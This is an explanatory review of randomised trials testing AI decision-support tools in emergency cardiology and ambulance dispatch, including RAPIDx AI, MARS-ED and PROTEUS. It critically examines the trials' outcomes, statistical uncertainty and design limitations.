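A raised troponin shows that heart muscle is injured but not why. In a type 1 heart attack, a fatty plaque in the wall of a coronary artery ruptures, a clot forms on it, and the muscle beyond the clot loses its blood supply. In a type 2 heart attack, the muscle needs more oxygen than the blood delivers, for example because of a bleeding ulcer or a racing heart, but no plaque has ruptured. Sepsis, kidney disease, heart failure and hard exercise can also raise troponin without a heart attack. A level that changes between samples suggests that the injury is recent.

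The cause of a heart injury affects which tests make sense. A patient with a type 1 heart attack often needs invasive coronary angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube to the heart and injects dye to show the arteries on X-ray. According to the European Society of Cardiology (2024), nobody has shown that angiography helps patients with other kinds of heart injury. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with kidney disease comes in with pneumonia, a tight chest and high troponin. An emergency doctor without much training in cardiology might refer her for angiography, which risks bleeding and further kidney damage, when she needs antibiotics.

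The RAPIDx AI software gave doctors the probability of each type of heart attack and of acute or chronic heart injury. According to the American College of Cardiology, it also estimated the patient's outlook and recommended treatments. The trial included 12 city and rural emergency departments in South Australia. The investigators randomly assigned six to use the software and six to continue as before. Between April and December 2023, they enrolled 14,131 adults who had a troponin test. The main analysis covers the 3,029 with raised troponin whose doctors suspected a heart problem. Their average age was about 75.

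| Outcome | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or unplanned cardiovascular readmission within six months | 408 of 1,568 (26.0%) | 385 of 1,461 (26.4%) |
| Invasive angiography in patients not classed as type 1 | 66 of 1,265 (5.2%) | 112 of 1,186 (9.4%) |
| Statin prescribed to patients classed as type 1 | 248 of 303 (82%) | 187 of 275 (68%) |
| Death or heart attack within 30 days of going home from the emergency department | 40 of 4,664 (0.86%) | 48 of 4,350 (1.1%) |

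The software made no detectable difference to the main outcome, shown in the first row (hazard ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.14). That interval is consistent with an effect of up to about three percentage points in either direction. Kristina Lambrakis, the trial's lead author, thinks doctors would have to use the software's advice more before patients' outcomes improved. Six months is also a short time to see a benefit from statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks over years.

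### Fewer angiograms

The software classed only about 19% of patients in the main analysis as having a type 1 heart attack. Among the rest, angiography was 4.2 percentage points less common in the hospitals that had the software, which is one fewer angiogram for every 24 patients, or about 53 fewer in total. This is one of the few randomised results to suggest that a machine-learning tool can reduce invasive testing in emergency patients, and the investigators detected no rise in harm, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it.

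Angiography was a secondary outcome, and the trial found no effect on its main outcome. The patients came from 12 hospitals, about 200 from each, and hospitals differ in how readily they refer people for procedures. If the patients had been independent of each other, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for so large a gap. With an ICC (the similarity between patients at the same hospital) of 0.01, the gap would only just be statistically significant, and with an ICC of 0.02 it would not be. Neither the European Society of Cardiology nor the American College of Cardiology gives a confidence interval for the gap. One or two usual-care hospitals with cardiologists keen to use angiography could have produced much of the difference.

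The reassuring 30-day safety comparison covers everyone who went home directly from the emergency department, including the many patients with a normal troponin, but angiography is mainly considered for patients who stay in hospital. For those patients the relevant figure is the six-month outcome, which can't reveal a small harm. If five of the 53 people who avoided an angiogram had a heart attack that it would have prevented, preventing those five events would have lowered the rate in the software group only from 26.0% to 25.7%, a difference that no trial of this size could detect.

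The software also decided which patients counted as "not type 1". If it wrongly put a patient with a ruptured plaque in that group and the doctor skipped the angiogram, the trial would count this as an unnecessary procedure avoided. The American College of Cardiology thinks that doctors may have reclassified some patients in the type 1 group after further tests. If an independent panel diagnosed every patient, its diagnoses would show how many of the skipped angiograms were unnecessary.

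The evidence is better for patients sent home. If they are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.65 percentage points fewer deaths and heart attacks with the software to 0.16 more. The trial makes it unlikely that the software caused more than about two extra events per 1,000 patients sent home, or three or four if patients at the same hospital are slightly alike (an ICC of 0.001). This would satisfy a doctor who accepts a 1% risk, but one who wants 0.1% would find the risk too high in both groups. However, the count includes deaths from any cause, many of which would have been unrelated to a missed heart attack.

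Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes among patients* (2024) describes signs of benefit among all 14,131 patients, of whom 9.4% had one of the main outcome events with the software and 10.4% without it. Subtracting the 3,029 patients in the main analysis leaves about 11,100, whose rates were about 4.8% and 6.1%. The patients in the main analysis, who had a raised troponin and a suspected heart problem, did equally well in both groups, so the gap comes from the other patients. It seems more likely that the two sets of hospitals were treating somewhat different populations than that the software's estimates of outlook helped doctors with these other patients, because a tool built to explain a raised troponin should do most for people who have one. If the populations did differ, that could also have affected the angiography result.

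The trial was designed to enrol 20,000 patients and measure its main outcome at 12 months (Khan, Lambrakis and colleagues, 2025), but the results presented in September 2024 cover fewer patients and only six months. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published a full paper on the results, which would help to settle some of these questions. More patients from the same 12 hospitals would have added little information. The 12-month outcomes would be more useful, especially for patients who did not have an angiogram.

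RAPIDx AI also provides little evidence about triage on arrival. The software can't work until somebody has ordered a troponin test, so it can't help a patient whose heart attack feels like indigestion and whose triage nurse doesn't suspect a heart problem. It works more like a tool for ruling out the need for the next test, and a miss would have the same consequences as a miss by such a tool.

### A risk score that changed one plan in 644

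The Dutch trial MARS-ED tested RISKINDEX, a score that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to predict a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. Researchers at Maastricht University Medical Center developed the score and ran the trial in their own emergency department. They enrolled adults under the care of internal medicine doctors and randomly assigned 644 to have their score shown to the doctor and 659 to usual care.

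Doctors in both groups first assessed the patient, made a plan and then answered a few questions. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) lists all the questions, which included how worried the doctor was and how ill the patient seemed, each on a scale of 1 to 10, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would surprise the doctor. Doctors in the first group saw the score only after answering, and then said whether it changed their plan.

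ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for the score (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), compared with 0.76 for the doctors' rating of severity, 0.74 for their level of concern and 0.73 for the surprise question. Ties between patients account for part of the gap, as they do with acuity levels. The score also had a higher AUROC than three standard scores for acute illness, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.75.

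Doctors changed their plan for one of 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. In a subgroup of cases, doctors rated how much the score had added, and the median rating was only 2.

With one change in 644, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, which would still be very low for a tool meant to guide treatment, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The researchers also defined a change broadly. The registry entry, which the website Syfrah reproduces, lists changes in treatment, extra investigations, and limits on treatment such as a decision not to resuscitate.

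The score may have added little in some cases because doctors had already seen the same blood results. It matched their expectations in 47% of cases, but was higher than they expected in 27% and lower in 25%. Doctors therefore kept more than 300 plans unchanged even though the score differed from their own view of the patient.

A better explanation is that a high risk of death is a poor guide to whether a patient will benefit from testing or treatment, which is what matters in the threshold formula. A 90-year-old with advanced cancer may have a 40% chance of dying within the month and gain nothing from another scan. A 30-year-old with early appendicitis has a very small chance of dying but needs an operation. Doctors had also already decided to admit 62.5% of the patients in the trial, so for many of them a high score would only have confirmed that decision.

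The score was also not precise enough to force a decision. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all possible thresholds, was 0.33, compared with 0.20 to 0.22 for the doctors' answers and about 0.07 for guessing. On average, about two of every three patients the model flagged as likely to die would have survived the month.

Timing probably made matters worse, because the score arrived about two hours into the visit, when the doctor had examined the patient, settled on a plan and just described it to a researcher. Changing the plan then meant admitting that the first one was wrong. The researchers had a good reason for this order, because it let them measure the doctors' judgement before the software could influence it, and it protects patients against automation bias. But it also means the trial can't show what doctors would have done if they had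 seen the same score before deciding on a plan.

The trial's design also limits its findings. The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so they could have applied what they learned from the scores to patients receiving usual care. The trial was a pilot at one hospital and enrolled patients only when researchers were available. These limitations could have hidden a modest effect on admissions or length of stay, but they can't explain why doctors left their plans unchanged 643 times after seeing a score.

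A follow-up trial could pair the score with an action, such as a review by a senior doctor within half an hour for any patient who scores above a set threshold. The sepsis trial in which an alert went to a pharmacist suggests that this would work better than displaying the score alone. Syfrah's registry entry lists the main results paper, which van Dam and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in December 2025.

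### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a tool that advised dispatchers as they decided which patient should get an ambulance. The trial took place before patients reached hospital, at two ambulance dispatch centres in Sweden, and covered situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting when one ambulance became free. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was lower. In the other half, the computer calculated the risks but did not show them. In both groups, the dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

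The model had 2,367 inputs, mostly answers to the nurses' standard questions and words from their notes. It predicted four things: an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment on the way, and admission to hospital or death. The team gave the first the most weight. They judged the decisions by a separate measure, the National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs into one number. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose score was worst when a crew arrived.

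Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), or one more correct choice for every 17 situations. Because the team randomised whole situations, patients who gained from the reordering were always in the same group as those who lost, so the result fairly reflects its overall effect.

The result is fragile, though. The team had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because one researcher had to include the study in a doctoral thesis. They wrote the analysis scripts before extracting the outcomes, so they are unlikely to have stopped because the results looked good. But small trials that just reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, and this one may have done so. Pilot data had suggested that dispatchers would be right 65.3% of the time and the model 70.3%, so dispatchers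 who always followed the model would be expected to gain 5 percentage points. The observed gain was 5.8.

The percentages are also all inflated, because the team counted ties as correct. If a fifth of the situations were ties between two patients, a dispatcher who chose at random would score 60%, so 62.5% would be barely better than guessing. The tool's advantage over usual practice would be unaffected. Choosing between two patients whom a nurse has already judged to be low-priority is evidently hard, which may be why advice helped.

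Vital signs also miss some urgent problems. A teenager with a twisted testicle can have a normal pulse and blood pressure, so a dispatcher's choice to send the ambulance to an older man with a mild fever instead would count as correct in the trial. The monitoring committee found no safety incidents, but the trial was not designed to find patients harmed by waiting.

This trial's model was weaker than the one in MARS-ED but had a larger effect on what staff did. Its dispatchers had to choose someone, had little information of their own and received the advice just before choosing. The settings are too different to prove that timing was the reason, but I would expect advice given just before the decision to influence nurses at triage too, where they must assign a level within minutes.

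### Selecting patients for angiography

One randomised trial outside emergency departments did count the patients whom an AI-assisted decision missed. *PROTEUS* (Upton, Akerman and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 2,341 people having a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart at work, at 20 British centres. Doctors then decided whether to refer each patient for invasive angiography, and for a random half they had help from software that analysed the scan.

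Medical Xpress (2024) gives the number of correct referrals in each group. Upton and colleagues report a sensitivity of 64.2% with the software and 55.1% without it, and the missed cases in the table below are calculated from these figures.

| | With the software | Doctors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for angiography | 49 | 36 |
| Severe disease found | 34 | 27 |
| No severe disease found | 15 | 9 |
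| Not referred, but had an acute coronary event or died within six months | 19 | 22 |

With the software, doctors found severe disease in seven more patients and missed it in three fewer, but they also referred six more patients who did not have it. All of these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, most people would accept the extra referrals in exchange for the better detection.

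The trial set out to show that decisions with the software were non-inferior to, meaning not meaningfully worse than, decisions without it. This required ruling out an AUROC more than 0.05 lower. The AUROC was 0.09 higher with the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 lower to 0.39 higher. The trial therefore failed because its estimate was too imprecise, and there was no sign that the software made decisions worse. Ultromics, which sells the software, blames a lower referral rate than expected. Only 85 patients had a referral, which supports this explanation. Two of the researchers, Ross Upton and Paul Leeson, co-founded Ultromics, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

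The trial also judged decisions to refer and not to refer by different standards. A referral was correct if angiography found disease severe enough to need a stent or bypass, while a decision not to refer was correct if the patient went six months without an acute event. A patient with a badly narrowed artery who stayed well for six months would therefore count as a success for the software if doctors referred him and for usual care if they didn't. This form of verification bias makes both sensitivities look higher than they would if every patient had had an angiogram.

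A Canadian trial, CarDIA-AI, will measure unnecessary angiography more directly. Its protocol, *Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography*, describes outpatients in Ontario referred for invasive angiography. During central triage, software estimates their risk, and low-risk patients can have a CT scan of the arteries instead. The main outcome is the share of patients whose invasive angiogram shows normal arteries or only minor narrowing. These are not emergency patients, but a similar count in RAPIDx AI would have shown whether the angiograms doctors skipped were unhelpful.

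Trials in cardiology generally share a weakness, in that they measure what staff do more often than what happens to patients. Ong, Johnson and Leeson reviewed 31 randomised trials in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026). Twenty-two trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but those outcomes were mostly steps in care, and only seven of the 31 trials had a low risk of bias. In the pooled trials of software that interprets images, the risk of major cardiac events was 26% lower with the software (risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.96). The reviewers rated the certainty of all their pooled evidence as low or very low.

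### How many trials measured missed diagnoses

None of the three trials in emergency care compared patients' first diagnoses with their final ones. Each recorded something that overlaps with a miss:

| Trial | Nearest measure of a missed case | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAPIDx AI | Death or heart attack within 30 days of going home | Missed conditions that caused neither |
| MARS-ED | Death within 31 days | Errors that were not fatal |
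| Spangler and colleagues | The sicker patient waiting for a later ambulance | Urgent conditions with normal vital signs |

The Infermedica study in Istanbul may be a fourth randomised trial. Boğa describes a computer choosing the patients from about 69,000 visits, after exclusions such as a later transfer to another hospital. Transfers happen after triage, so it is unclear how nurses knew, when patients arrived, which of them to triage with the assigned system. The study's chart review for triage errors comes closer to counting missed diagnoses than anything in the table.

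Two other live tests are relevant to triage, though published accounts of them do not mention random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 review, found that most studies measured only how well a model predicts. One exception was a study of a system by Tsai and colleagues that flags patients likely to need an ECG within two hours of triage. With the system, staff missed fewer ECGs and were better at detecting actionable heart rhythm problems within 48 hours. This result is encouraging for early-order tools because it suggests that some patients on the standard pathway never get a test they need, and that a prompt at triage can help them.

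The other is a decision tree at Mayo Clinic Arizona, which researchers built from a machine-learning model that predicts who will need an emergency bed. Staff can follow it without software. Healthcare Innovation's *Study: Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding* reports that visits became 11 minutes (4.2%) shorter in a 13-week field trial with 11,015 patients. This reduction is close to the 5% at Yale, and a seasonal change could produce a difference of that size at either site.

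*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* is the protocol for a British trial that will look for missed fractures in emergency departments and minor injury units at four hospital trusts. For six months, each site will alternate monthly between using and not using software that highlights possible fractures on X-rays, with the starting condition randomly assigned. Because each site is compared with itself, lasting differences between hospitals matter much less than they did in RAPIDx AI. However, staff might get better at spotting fractures while using the software and keep that skill in the months without it, which would make the software look less useful.

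The trial's main outcome is the number of "inappropriate healthcare contacts", which include both needless referrals to a fracture clinic and repeat visits to hospital. A needless referral often follows a false positive and a repeat visit can follow a missed fracture, so adding them together treats the two errors as equally bad. If the software prevented 50 needless referrals but caused 20 more patients to return with a missed fracture, the total would fall by 30, which would count as an improvement. Patients and doctors could judge whether that trade-off was worthwhile only if the investigators also published the two counts separately.
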